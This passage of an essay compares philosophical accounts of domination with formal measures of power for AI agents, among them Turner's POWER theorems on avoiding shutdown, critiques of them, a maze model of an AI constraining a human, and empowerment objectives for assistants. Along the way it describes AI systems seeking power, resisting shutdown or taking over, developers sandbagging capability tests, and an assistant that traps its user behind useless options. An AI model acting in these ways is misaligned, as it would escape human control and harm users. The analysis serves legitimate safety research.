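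Simpson makes this argument about the state. The state protects citizens from one another, and Pettit relies on the people to control the state by being ready to protest and, as a last resort, to revolt. No citizen can carry out a revolution alone, so the people can have this power only because they could combine. Simpson concludes that Pettit faces a dilemma. If people have power merely because they could combine, they dominate every individual, including kings and presidents. If they don't, the state dominates everyone.

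One possible solution, which Simpson considers, is a test from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. We imagine one person deciding to interfere while everyone else's intentions stay the same. Suppose it takes three people to throw Ana out, and Ben and Carla already want to. On this test, Dan and Eva each dominate her, because either could be the third. Each has a swing, like France in the Council of Ministers. If all four wish her well, nobody has a swing, so nobody dominates her.

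Simpson replies that this test misses powers that people plainly have. Holidaymakers on a beach can form a chain and pull a swimmer to safety, although none could do it alone. Three officials who must turn their keys at the same moment can launch a nuclear strike. He therefore adds a test in which we imagine all the members of a group deciding to interfere together, and Ana's neighbours pass it easily. He also points out that she would be wise to stay in their favour even when all four wish her well, and Pettit himself takes the need to ingratiate oneself as a mark of domination.

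The beach example is convincing, but most groups of strangers are harder to organise than the holidaymakers, who can all see the swimmer and one another and need only a single shout.

### What a group needs besides strength

Lovett and Pettit build their reply on this difference. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past many people who live nearby. Any two of them could attack her if they worked together. But even if two of them want to, they can't unless each knows that the other wants to and they have a time and place to meet. Asking around would be risky, since most people would be appalled. The two might become able to attack her, but they aren't able to yet.

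Lovett and Pettit use the term "capable team" for a group that lacks only the wish to act, and that would know what its members wanted and how to act on it if they had that wish. Such a team dominates. Their example is a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, where the white customers all knew that if one of them told a Black customer to get out, the rest would back the order. They dominated that customer even when none of them said anything.

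This also gives Lovett and Pettit an answer about the state. Citizens of a healthy democracy can be a capable team against a government that breaks the constitution, because protesters can count on support. Someone who tried to raise a mob against a randomly chosen neighbour could expect condemnation instead. That is probably true, but mobs seldom choose their targets at random. Ingham and Lovett mention boycotts of shops that voluntarily desegregated during the civil rights era, which shows that citizens who are good at organising can turn on an unpopular minority or its allies.

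Ingham and Lovett also show why shared wishes may not be enough. Their model has two possible attackers, but it works the same way with three. Suppose Ben, Carla and Dan would each gain 10 if Ana left, each would lose 2 by taking part in an attempt to throw her out, and the attempt needs all three. If each expects the other two to join in, each gains 8 by joining, and they throw her out. If each expects the others to stay at home, each would just lose 2 by joining, so nobody does, even if the gain rises from 10 to 1,000. The three have the same strength and wishes in both cases, but they have power over Ana only in the first.

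A group's power can depend on its members' expectations. Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of India's lowest caste group, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. He argues that the villagers dominate the Dalit even after they all reject the caste system, since only their moral convictions stop them from interfering. Ingham and Lovett reply that if the villagers all believe that the others have rejected it too, a villager who changed his mind would expect no support and do nothing. But if people in the area are known to enforce caste rules together, the villagers at the well dominate the Dalit even if all of them happen to have rejected those rules.

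### When a group is an agent

Some groups, called group agents, are much better organised than a capable team. Lovett and Pettit take their account of them from *Group Agency* (2011), which Pettit wrote with Christian List. The members of a group agent have organised themselves so that they reliably form common judgements about how things stand, keep reasonably coherent common purposes, and coordinate to pursue those purposes in light of those judgements. Companies usually do this through a hierarchy, promoting people who fall in line and dismissing those who don't. The voters of a country with several parties don't meet these conditions, because they disagree about too much.

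A group can find it hard to form common judgements. Suppose Ben, Carla and Dan are a residents' committee that should fine Ana if the rules ban drums and she played the drums. Ben believes both. Carla thinks the rules ban drums but that Ana was only playing a recording. Dan thinks Ana played real drums but that the rules allow them. A majority believes that the rules ban drums and a majority believes that Ana played them, but only Ben would fine her. If the committee voted separately on all three questions, it would contradict itself. To act as one agent, it needs a procedure for avoiding this, such as letting the first two votes settle the third.

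A group agent can make decisions in an open-ended range of situations, while a team organised to boycott one shop can only affect that shop. But a group doesn't need this flexibility to dominate someone. Pettit now includes groups that only follow ready-made plans for a few situations among those that can dominate. In his example, a team of lifeguards would dominate the people on a beach if it had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

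### One message away

Kolodny doubts that any of this makes domination rarer. As Pettit reports, Kolodny asks in *The Pecking Order* (2023) whether you would suffer interference if every other will wanted to interfere with you, and thinks you plausibly would. Pettit replies by separating two kinds of possibility. If it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, that agent has power over you now. The possibility *that* such an agent will come into being is only a risk, and how much you should worry about it depends on how likely it is.

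Kolodny replies that people's ignorance of their own strength is hardly an outside constraint on them, and that they will probably discover that strength. Pettit accepts the second point but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists.

The distinction works well for the jogger. It works less well for neighbours who have a group chat. Lovett and Pettit admit that if one slave had three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, they might find it so easy to organise that he would have good reason to fear them. They still say that the masters don't dominate him until they have met the conditions for a capable team. This is an awkward result. A single master who will almost certainly never interfere dominates his slave, but three masters who could combine by sending one message do not, even though sending a message takes less effort than crossing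 a lawn to find a foreman. Simpson had warned that a ruling of this kind would cut domination off from the reasons for caring about it. (He continued the exchange in *Freedom and Trust* (2019).)

It seems better to treat the effort of organising as one more thing that makes power harder to use. The game in Ingham and Lovett can include this effort, but whoever writes down the game has to decide what the players can do before they act. If Ben, Carla and Dan can text one another first, they will probably all turn up. If the game leaves texting out, they may all stay at home. Requiring organisation therefore defeats the claim that everyone dominates everyone, but whether a group dominates someone then depends on how easily it could organise, which is a matter of degree.

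That is still progress, because officials can investigate how easily people could organise. They can look for agreements, common owners, shared channels of communication and a history of acting together. The law can also make organising harder. Ingham and Lovett note that all the firms in a competitive market could raise the price by cutting production together. Laws against price-fixing stop the firms from arranging this, but don't make it impossible. Some AI rules count affiliated companies as one, which covers groups that have already organised but not independent companies that could reach an informal agreement.

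### Does a mugger need society's help?

A mugger with a gun needs no coalition, and Pettit counts him as dominating his victim. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the ability to shoot is enough, the mugger dominates everyone in the park, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person at gunpoint, domination no longer differs from interference. Pettit can exclude the people the mugger hasn't seen, since a power holder must know what they can do, but Gädeke doesn't think this resolves the dilemma.

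Her solution is that domination requires norms and practices that systematically give some people power over others. Imagine a society that tolerates men who rob women. The mugger dominates the women he has noticed, because he will get away with robbing them no matter who turns up. He doesn't dominate the men, although he could shoot them just as easily, because someone would punish him for it. In a society without such norms, he dominates nobody, although he is still dangerous to everybody. On this view, Ana's neighbours dominate her only if such norms or practices give them power over her, for example if prejudice against her means that nobody would stop them.

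Gädeke calls the many people who sustain such norms without dominating anyone themselves "peripheral agents". Nicholas Vrousalis, whom Abizadeh groups with her, calls them "regulators". Abizadeh observes that almost all social power depends on a social structure in this broad sense. Even someone strong enough to lift a boulder can do so only if other people don't prevent it. If so, Gädeke can't distinguish the mugger from the slave owner by the mere presence of a structure, and must rely on her further requirement that the structure systematically put one group above another.

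Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that this account escapes Kolodny's charge that domination is everywhere, because the mere ability to interfere no longer counts. That is true, but ignoring that ability makes the account less useful for preventing harm. A law on carrying guns, for example, should cover the mugger whether or not society approves of mugging. Gädeke also sets aside beings so powerful that they would need nobody's support, such as a deity or an alien, on the ground that no human being could have such power over others. Anyone who worries about an AI system that people could no longer stop has to consider such beings.

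Gädeke goes further, arguing that a woman in a sexist society suffers domination even if she has arranged her life so that no man is in a position to interfere with her, because the society's norms still deny her equal standing. Gädeke calls this systemic domination, whereas Pettit would say that the woman is only at risk of domination.

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, asks who the dominator is supposed to be. It can't be the peripheral agents, since Gädeke says they don't dominate the woman. It can't easily be the men whom the norms favour either, because some of them have no power to affect her. He concludes that Gädeke is describing social hierarchy, which he thinks is the real evil in slavery and caste. One example they discuss is a taxi driver who passes a Black passenger to pick up a white one. The driver doesn't interfere with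 anybody's choice, but white people in that city have a power that Black people lack.

This objection to the word "domination" is persuasive, but hierarchy would be a poor basis for a threshold on companies. Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be superior or inferior to one another, so his complaint could apply to a company's executives but not to the company or its AI system. He also holds that an unused ability isn't enough to make someone a superior. Icardi illustrates this with a gentle giant who could crush a community but has moved to a nearby hill because he doesn't want to harm anyone. On Kolodny's view the giant is nobody's superior, while on Pettit's he dominates the whole community as long as only his good nature keeps him on the hill.

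## An agent in a small simulated world: power averaged over goals

Pettit tests for domination by imagining that the master's wishes change. Researchers in reinforcement learning have quantified a similar idea. They vary an agent's goals, work out how well it could do at each one, and take the average. Turner, Smith and colleagues call this average POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), using capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word. They wanted to clarify a dispute about whether almost any goal would give a highly intelligent AI system a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

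### One door, two doors, three doors

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor. It will go through one of the doors, which will lock behind it, and stay in that room forever. Each room pays a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The robot's POWER in the corridor is

POWER<sub>*D*</sub>(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average over *R* of [*V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the robot's present state, the corridor. *R* is a reward function, which gives a number to every state, and *D* specifies how likely each reward function is. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count, since a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by *γ<sup>t</sup>*. *V*\* is the total discounted reward the robot would collect from *s* onwards if it followed the best possible policy.

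The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the robot gets the corridor's reward whatever it does. The later steps have weights *γ*, *γ*², …, which add up to *γ*/(1 − *γ*), so multiplying by (1 − *γ*)/*γ* turns the total into an average reward per step.

The best policy is to enter the room that pays most, so POWER here is just the average of the highest reward. Suppose there are *k* rooms, with independent rewards that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that all of them are below *x* is *x<sup>k</sup>*, and the average of the highest is

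∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − *x<sup>k</sup>*) d*x* = *k*/(*k* + 1)

That gives 1/2 for one door, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. Each extra door adds less than the one before.

A robot with only one door has no choice to make, yet it scores 1/2. Turner and colleagues get the same score for an agent in permanent shutdown. Barry would call this luck. The score of 1/2 resembles Luxembourg's 50% chance of getting the result it voted for, so only the part of a score above 1/2 reflects what the robot can do.

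### A better-paid single door

A robot with one door can have more POWER than a robot with two. If the room behind the single door gives a reward between 0.8 and 1, and the other rooms still give rewards between 0 and 1, the one-door robot's POWER is 0.9 and the two-door robot's is 2/3. The ranking has reversed although neither robot has gained or lost a door. The two-door robot would need ten doors to overtake the other.

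Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the choice of *D*. If the only reward function in *D* rewards shutdown and nothing else, an agent in shutdown has the most POWER possible. Napel and Widgrén had the same problem when they averaged over voters' ideal points.

Turner and colleagues solve this by counting permutations, which are the different ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose the left door leads to room 1, and the right door leads to a hall where the robot can enter room 2 or room 3. One of the three rooms gives a reward between 0.8 and 1, and the other two each give a reward between 0 and 1.

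| Room that pays 0.8 to 1 | POWER after going left | POWER after going right |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Room 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Room 3 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Going right gives more POWER in two cases out of three. Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever bounded distribution we start with, going right gives more POWER in at least as many permutations as going left does. Swapping the rewards of rooms 1 and 2 turns every case in which going left gives more POWER into one in which going right does. The general theorem requires the options in one state to include a copy of the options in the other, after some relabeling of the states.

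A related theorem concerns what an agent would do. In the video game Pac-Man, a player is stuck on a "game over" screen once the ghosts catch them, but can still reach thousands of other situations by staying alive. A patient agent therefore does best by staying alive for most permutations of any reward function. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would tend to avoid shutdown.

### What the theorems leave open

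The vote counts every permutation once, but Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others in practice, because designers try to choose good rewards. They also assume that the world is finite, and that the agent can observe all of it and always finds the best policy. They say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theorems to many ways of making decisions that don't always find the best policy.

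Moving to the state with the most POWER is also not always best. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can move to a state with POWER 3/4, which leads to three possible endings, or to a state with POWER 2/3, which leads to two of those three. The first state is a detour unless the agent wants the third ending. If rewards are drawn uniformly at random, moving to the state with less POWER is best two-thirds of the time.

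### A lottery ticket and a hidden door

POWER can be calculated without knowing what the holder wants, but it depends on which actions the holder has and how patient it is. It also assumes that the holder has perfect skill. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you choose the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery.

They deal with this by replacing the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example an agent first goes left or right. On the left are two endings that are easy to find. On the right is one easy ending, along with two that the agent reaches only by picking exactly the right action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, the scores are:

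| | POWER on the left | POWER on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows every action's result | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Agent that knows only the easy endings | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A more knowledgeable agent has more power on the right, and a less knowledgeable one has more on the left. This seems correct, but it makes the definition depend more on the agent. A regulator who used it for an AI system would have to test what the system knows how to do, and a developer could lower the score by having the system perform badly on the test. Assuming perfect skill avoids that problem but treats every holder as able to find the hidden door.

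### Thorstad's Dreamland

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and at greater length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), that theorems of this kind give little support to the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. Power would help agents achieve many different goals, but it doesn't follow that they would pursue it, let alone so far that people permanently lost control. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

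This is a good objection to predicting behaviour from POWER. It is a weaker objection to defining power that way, because a threshold can be set on what a holder could do without predicting that the holder will do it.

Another of Thorstad's objections does affect the definition. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. It can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep. By the logic of the theorems, most permutations of rewards now favour going to Dreamland. If Dreamland has 99 states with independent, uniform rewards, and the agent can stay in whichever it likes best, its POWER there is 0.99, far higher than that of the robot with three real rooms.

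Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues can respond in two ways. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then we could make AI systems safe by telling them about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

The second response is more plausible. If all 99 states must have the same reward, POWER in Dreamland falls to 1/2, the same as in shutdown. But then somebody has to decide which differences between states matter before calculating POWER, as Lukes said of any attempt to add up an agent's powers. A company measuring its own AI system could change the score just by describing the possible outcomes in more or less detail.

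Thorstad also says that the theorems allow an agent to seek power by shutting itself down, if it regards shutdown as best. That is true if *D* contains only the agent's actual goal. POWER then measures how well the agent can do by its own standards, so an agent that wants very little can have high POWER. If *D* contains a wider range of goals, shutdown no longer counts as seeking power, because an agent that had shut down could do nothing if its goal changed, just as a contented slave could do nothing if the master turned hostile.

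Much of the remaining dispute is about designers. Thorstad compares an AI system to someone who could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but that gives us no reason to expect a decent person not to help. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. Turner's answer to this kind of evidence, in his dissertation, is that an AI system may know what people want and still not do it. A chat reply is weak evidence of what a system would do with a real opportunity, and no evidence of what it is able to do.

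### Striking a name or adding two tickets

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how far we can rank situations by power without assuming anything substantial about the agent's goals. He describes each situation by the lotteries available in it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

If an agent can do everything it could do yesterday and more, it can't be worse off by its own standards, whatever its goals are. Survival is usually an example, because a living agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all it could do if it were dead. More money or computing power may even extend what the agent can achieve in every direction, in which case it does strictly better unless it is indifferent between all outcomes.

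These comparisons need no distribution of goals, which makes them attractive to a regulator. If a company keeps all its old abilities and adds a new one, we don't need to know its goals to say that its power has grown. But Tarsney points out that most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others.

His main result concerns choices of this kind. Here is a more familiar version of his example with four outcomes. Two committees each fill a job by drawing lots among the same four candidates, who start with one ticket each. Ana, on the first committee, may remove one candidate's ticket, which leaves each of the others with a 1/3 chance. Ben, on the second, may give one candidate two extra tickets, which raises that candidate's chance to 1/2 and leaves each of the others with 1/6.

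Someone who is easy to please would be happy with anybody except one terrible candidate. Someone who is hard to please wants only one particular friend to get the job. If a good result is worth 1 and a bad one 0, these are the best expected values:

| | Ana's position | Ben's position |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| POWER with uniform rewards | 0.6 | 0.6 |

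Ana's position is better for someone who wants to prevent a disaster, and Ben's is better for someone who wants one specific result. POWER with uniform rewards gives both positions the same score, but only because of the particular distribution and number of candidates. With five candidates, Ben's position would score slightly higher.

Tarsney proves that a better measure can't avoid this, because no ranking can both cover every pair of situations and guarantee that an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. We have to leave some pairs unranked, give up the guarantee, or assume more about what agents want. Coleman drew a similar distinction between the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it.

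Absolute power is an important exception. An agent that had it could bring about any outcome with certainty, so for every goal its position would be at least as good as any other. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks that the argument about power-seeking is more informative about AI systems with a real chance of taking over than about systems in a world with many strong rivals. This is awkward for a threshold, because the ranking is clearest for a holder who can already do almost anything, and by then it would be too late for a rule to prevent much.

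### Meek friends and bad chess players

Absolute power is not always frightening. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any one of them suggested something else, the others would agree. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, all at the same time.

The friends' power comes from how the others would respond. Turner and colleagues' formula treats other people as part of the environment, without specifying how they choose. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 LessWrong post by Stavrianos and Turner, models them explicitly. It starts with someone working on a group project, who can achieve almost any goal for the project if the teammates do whatever this person asks, but very little if they sabotage everything. Usually the teammates have their own goals, which partly overlap with the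 person's.

Stavrianos defines a player's POWER as the highest reward the player could expect while everyone else keeps to their present strategy, averaged over the goals the player might have. So the person on the project can gain or lose POWER when a teammate changes strategy, even if the person's own skills and options stay the same.

Oberman deliberately uses the hostile case when measuring the power of a person who takes advice from an AI system. The person's power is what they could guarantee themselves even if the system chose its messages to do them the most harm. This follows Pettit in not counting another agent's goodwill toward a person's power. Oberman's basic definition compares two situations one goal at a time instead of averaging over goals. It therefore needs no distribution over goals, but it leaves many pairs of situations unranked.

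Stavrianos's main result is about constant-sum games, such as chess, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same amount, so one player's gain is another's loss. If two beginners are playing chess badly, each could win by switching to excellent play while the other carried on as before, so both have the power to win even though they can't both win.

For example, in a simpler game, Ana and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ana gets 1 if the sides match, and Ben gets 1 if they don't.

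| Ana's strategy | Ben's strategy | Ana's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random | Always heads | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Random | Random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first row, Ana already wins every time, and Ben could win every time by switching to tails. When Ana starts choosing at random, Ben can no longer exploit her, so his POWER falls to 1/2. Hers stays the same because it depends on his strategy, not her own.

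Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER always adds up to at least the constant sum, which is 1 in this game. It equals that sum only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The total falls as players improve, because each has fewer mistakes to exploit. Adam Shimi, an early commenter on the post, thought the result was fairly obvious but said he had missed part of the point on a first reading. Turner had at first expected the total to be constant however well the players played.

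The result depends on a complete conflict of interests, which the meek friends don't have. POWER in Stavrianos's sense is also harder to measure. In the corridor, an observer needed only a list of rooms and a distribution of rewards. A regulator calculating an AI company's POWER in this sense would have to know how the company's rivals, customers and government would act.

The regulator couldn't learn the system's goals by looking up the rewards used in training, either. Turner's website now has a warning above Stavrianos's post against the misconception that reward functions specify an AI system's goals. Rewards change a system during training, but the system needn't end up pursuing them.

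### A human and an AI system in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) calculated POWER for two agents in a simulated maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system. The maze has 31 open cells on a 7-by-7 grid, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 ways to place the two agents. Each agent has a reward for each arrangement, unrelated to the other agent's reward.

The human agent first learns the best policy for its rewards in an environment where the AI agent isn't yet trying to achieve anything. The researchers then freeze this policy and let the AI agent find its own best policy against it. They repeat the procedure for many pairs of reward functions and average the results. The design is based on the idea that a powerful AI system would learn so much faster than people that their behavior would seem fixed.

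At first the agents could pass through each other, but the human agent still had less POWER when the AI agent had more choices. In one comparison, with the human agent in the same cell, its POWER was 0.680 when the AI agent was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI agent was at a junction. An AI agent at a junction can more easily move to an arrangement it likes, and that arrangement is no better than average for the human agent.

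Harris and Suo then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all the arrangements. A negative correlation means that arrangements good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They did this for short-sighted agents (*γ* = 0.1) and far-sighted ones (*γ* = 0.99). They also tried a rule that the agents couldn't occupy the same cell.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
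|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the agents' goals are unrelated. The rule made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents, because both lost options when they stood next to each other and so did better apart. It made the conflict worse for far-sighted agents. The AI agent's POWER was highest when the human agent was in a dead-end corridor and the AI agent was two steps from blocking the way out. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as the researchers raised *γ* above about 0.9.

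In an earlier experiment on a 3-by-3 grid, Harris gradually made the two agents' goals more alike. The correlation between their POWER stayed negative until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. That figure depends on how Harris mixed the goals, so it is weak evidence about how similar the goals of people and real AI systems would have to be.

The experiments show how one agent can lose POWER because another has more options, even if neither wants to harm the other. But the AI agent's POWER is what it could achieve with its best policy, while the human agent's is what it does achieve with a fixed policy, learned before the AI agent became capable. A person who found the corridor blocked would presumably try something else. The human agent's score therefore comes close to the exercise fallacy, because it measures what the agent gets rather than what it could get.

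### Two equals at a door

A reader asked Harris how this definition would apply to chess, where a player with pieces in the centre of the board seems to have a kind of power. Harris replied that the definition is of little use for a game between roughly equal players, because calculating power would require treating one of them as a superintelligent AI playing against a human. The same difficulty would arise with two AI companies, or two governments with similar AI systems.

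Harris had avoided letting both agents adapt to each other because the result would be a Nash equilibrium, and a game can have several. Suppose Ana and Ben reach a narrow door at the same moment. Whoever goes through first gets 1 and the other gets 0.5, but both get nothing if they both push forward or both wait. If everyone expects Ana to go first, her POWER is 1 and Ben's is 0.5. If everyone expects Ben to go first, the numbers are reversed, even though neither agent's strength or intelligence has changed.

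Ana might be able to influence which of these happens. In the discussion under Stavrianos's post, Turner mentions the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel wins by giving up options, because the other driver is then forced to swerve. Turner calls this an intriguing problem but leaves it outside the theory, which takes the other driver's strategy as given.

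## An AI assistant and its user: influence compared with getting what one wants

In a game of chicken, a driver who tears off the steering wheel has less influence over where the car goes but a better chance of winning. An AI assistant can also make its users more likely to get what they want while reducing their influence, or the reverse, so whether it gives people more power depends on which of the two we measure.

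The usual measure of influence is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the most information that an agent's actions could carry into later states of the world. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because owning a corkscrew leaves them better prepared.

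### Bits and capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose Ana has four buttons, and each lights a different lamp. Someone who sees the lamp knows which button she pressed. Finding that out would otherwise take two yes-or-no questions, so Ana can send 2 bits. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, only three results are possible, and she can send at most log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

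Unreliable buttons carry less information. If there are two buttons and two lamps, and the wrong lamp comes on 10% of the time, an observer who sees a lamp still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which button Ana pressed, so only 0.53 bits get through. If the wrong lamp comes on half the time, nothing gets through. But if the wrong lamp *always* comes on, Ana can send a full bit, because the observer can reverse what they see.

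The general formula for the information that actions *A* carry into later states *S* is

I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

where H(*S*) is the uncertainty about the state and H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The result depends on how often Ana presses each button. If she always presses the same one, the lamps tell us nothing. Empowerment is the highest value she could get by choosing those frequencies well, which engineers call the capacity of a channel.

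This calculation depends on which actions Ana has and what follows from them, including how other people and machines respond, but not on any goal, such as which lamp she would like to see. It also leaves out luck, so the robot with only one door, which had a POWER of 1/2, has an empowerment of 0.

### Seven useless switches

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show what can go wrong when an assistant tries to maximise its user's empowerment. We can picture their example as a hall with four rooms off it and a board of seven switches that do nothing except flip. The user wants to be in one of the rooms and has three steps. The assistant can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

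If the switches work, the user can flip one of the seven or wait at each of the three steps. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the doors work, the user can enter any of the four rooms at any step, or never enter one. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. Picking a room takes 2 of those bits, and the rest come from choosing when to go in.

An assistant that maximises empowerment will therefore turn on the switches and keep the doors shut, so the user can't reach any of the four rooms. A thousand switches would give the user almost 30 bits of empowerment, but the user still couldn't enter a room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the switches give the user more empowerment than open doors whenever there are more switches than rooms.

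The example is artificial and shows only that this can happen. But it's easy to imagine an app that offers thousands of colour schemes and hides the button for cancelling a subscription. A user could want a particular pattern of switches, but then that pattern belongs on a list of possible goals, and empowerment has no such list.

### Tea instead of coffee

Perhaps we should measure how much an observer can learn from the outcome about what the user wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this *goal revelation*. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It delivers the chosen drink 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down in the same way for both. An observer gains 1 bit of information about what the user wanted from seeing a drink and none from seeing a breakdown, so the average is 0.9 bits.

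Now someone swaps the wires, so the tea button produces coffee and the coffee button produces tea. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the user's chance of getting the right drink falls from 90% to zero. Empowerment is also unchanged, for the same reason that a lamp that is always wrong carries a full bit.

A real user would notice the swap after a drink or two and start pressing the other button. The calculation assumes that the user doesn't adapt, just as the human agent's policy was frozen in Harris and Suo's maze. Even a quick learner couldn't adapt to a machine that swapped its wires at random each time, but an observer who couldn't see the wiring would then learn nothing from the drink, and revelation would fall to zero. The problem is therefore most realistic when people see the result only once or too late, as they might with an assistant that files their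 tax return.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put goals back into the measure without asking which goal a person actually has. They first calculate how well the person could attain each possible goal *g* from the present state *s*:

- *C*(*s*, *g*) = 1 if the goal already holds.
- *C*(*s*, *g*) = 0 if everything has ended without it.
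- Otherwise, *C*(*s*, *g*) = *γ* × the average of *C*(*s*′, *g*) over the states *s*′ that might come next if the person pursued *g*.

This is the probability of attaining the goal, with a discount *γ* for each step of delay. If *γ* is 0.9 and the person is certain to succeed in two steps, *C* is 0.81. Individual power then adds up the results for all the goals:

*I*(*s*) = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *C*(*s*, *g*)<sup>*ζ*</sup>

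A person who can attain any of *k* goals with certainty and without delay has log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits of power. When the doors work, the user in the hall can attain any of four goals and so has 2 bits. When only the switches work, the user has no attainable goals to count.

The exponent *ζ* is greater than 1, so goals that a person can attain reliably count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest *ζ* = 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, can attain any one of four goals with probability 1/2. With *ζ* = 2, the squared probabilities sum to 4 × 1/4 = 1, so that person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

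Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for *I* from axioms. Renaming the goals or adding one that the person can't reach must not change the person's power. Power must rise if an easier goal becomes easier still and a harder one becomes harder by the same amount. Delaying every goal equally must not change the ranking of two situations. If someone's life splits into two parts that don't affect each other, their total power must be the sum of their power in each part. Together with some technical conditions, these axioms leave only the unit and the value of *ζ* open. The axioms for *C* are weaker and allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest.

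The axiom about easier and harder goals is the most doubtful one. With *ζ* = 2, a machine that always produces tea gives its user log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 0) = 0 bits. A machine that produces the requested drink 70% of the time and the other drink 30% of the time gives log<sub>2</sub>(0.49 + 0.49) ≈ −0.03 bits, so the user with no choice scores slightly higher. Empowerment ranks these machines more sensibly, at 0 bits for the first and 0.12 for the second.

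Luck can also raise the score when several goals can be met at once. If the first machine always adds a biscuit and a newspaper, and the list includes all three items as separate goals, its user scores log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.6 bits without being able to change anything. Barry would call this user lucky. This problem doesn't arise if the goals on the list exclude one another, but many things that people want are compatible.

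### A list of goals and a model of the person

Individual power doesn't depend on what the user wants today, but somebody has to supply a list of possible goals. Suppose one assistant lets its user choose among four drinks and another lets its user choose between two jobs. The drinks give 2 bits and the jobs give 1. If the user can also choose among three cities for each job, and the list treats each combination of job and city as a separate goal, the jobs give log<sub>2</sub> 6 ≈ 2.6 bits and the ranking reverses. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this danger and consider making every possible state of the world a goal. But then the result depends on how finely the model divides up the world, as it did in Thorstad's Dreamland.

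The calculation also needs a model of how the person would act in pursuit of each goal, including the mistakes they would make. Heitzig and Potham work out how many options an assistant should offer a user who chooses imperfectly. The following table applies their formulas to a user who is about seven times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one:

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power (*ζ* = 2) | Empowerment |
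|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

Empowerment keeps growing as the menu gets longer, while individual power is highest at about six options. That seems right, since the setting someone needs on a phone can be hard to find among many others. A more careful user would do best with a longer menu, so the same software gives different people different amounts of power. An assistant that underestimated its user would hide options the user could have handled.

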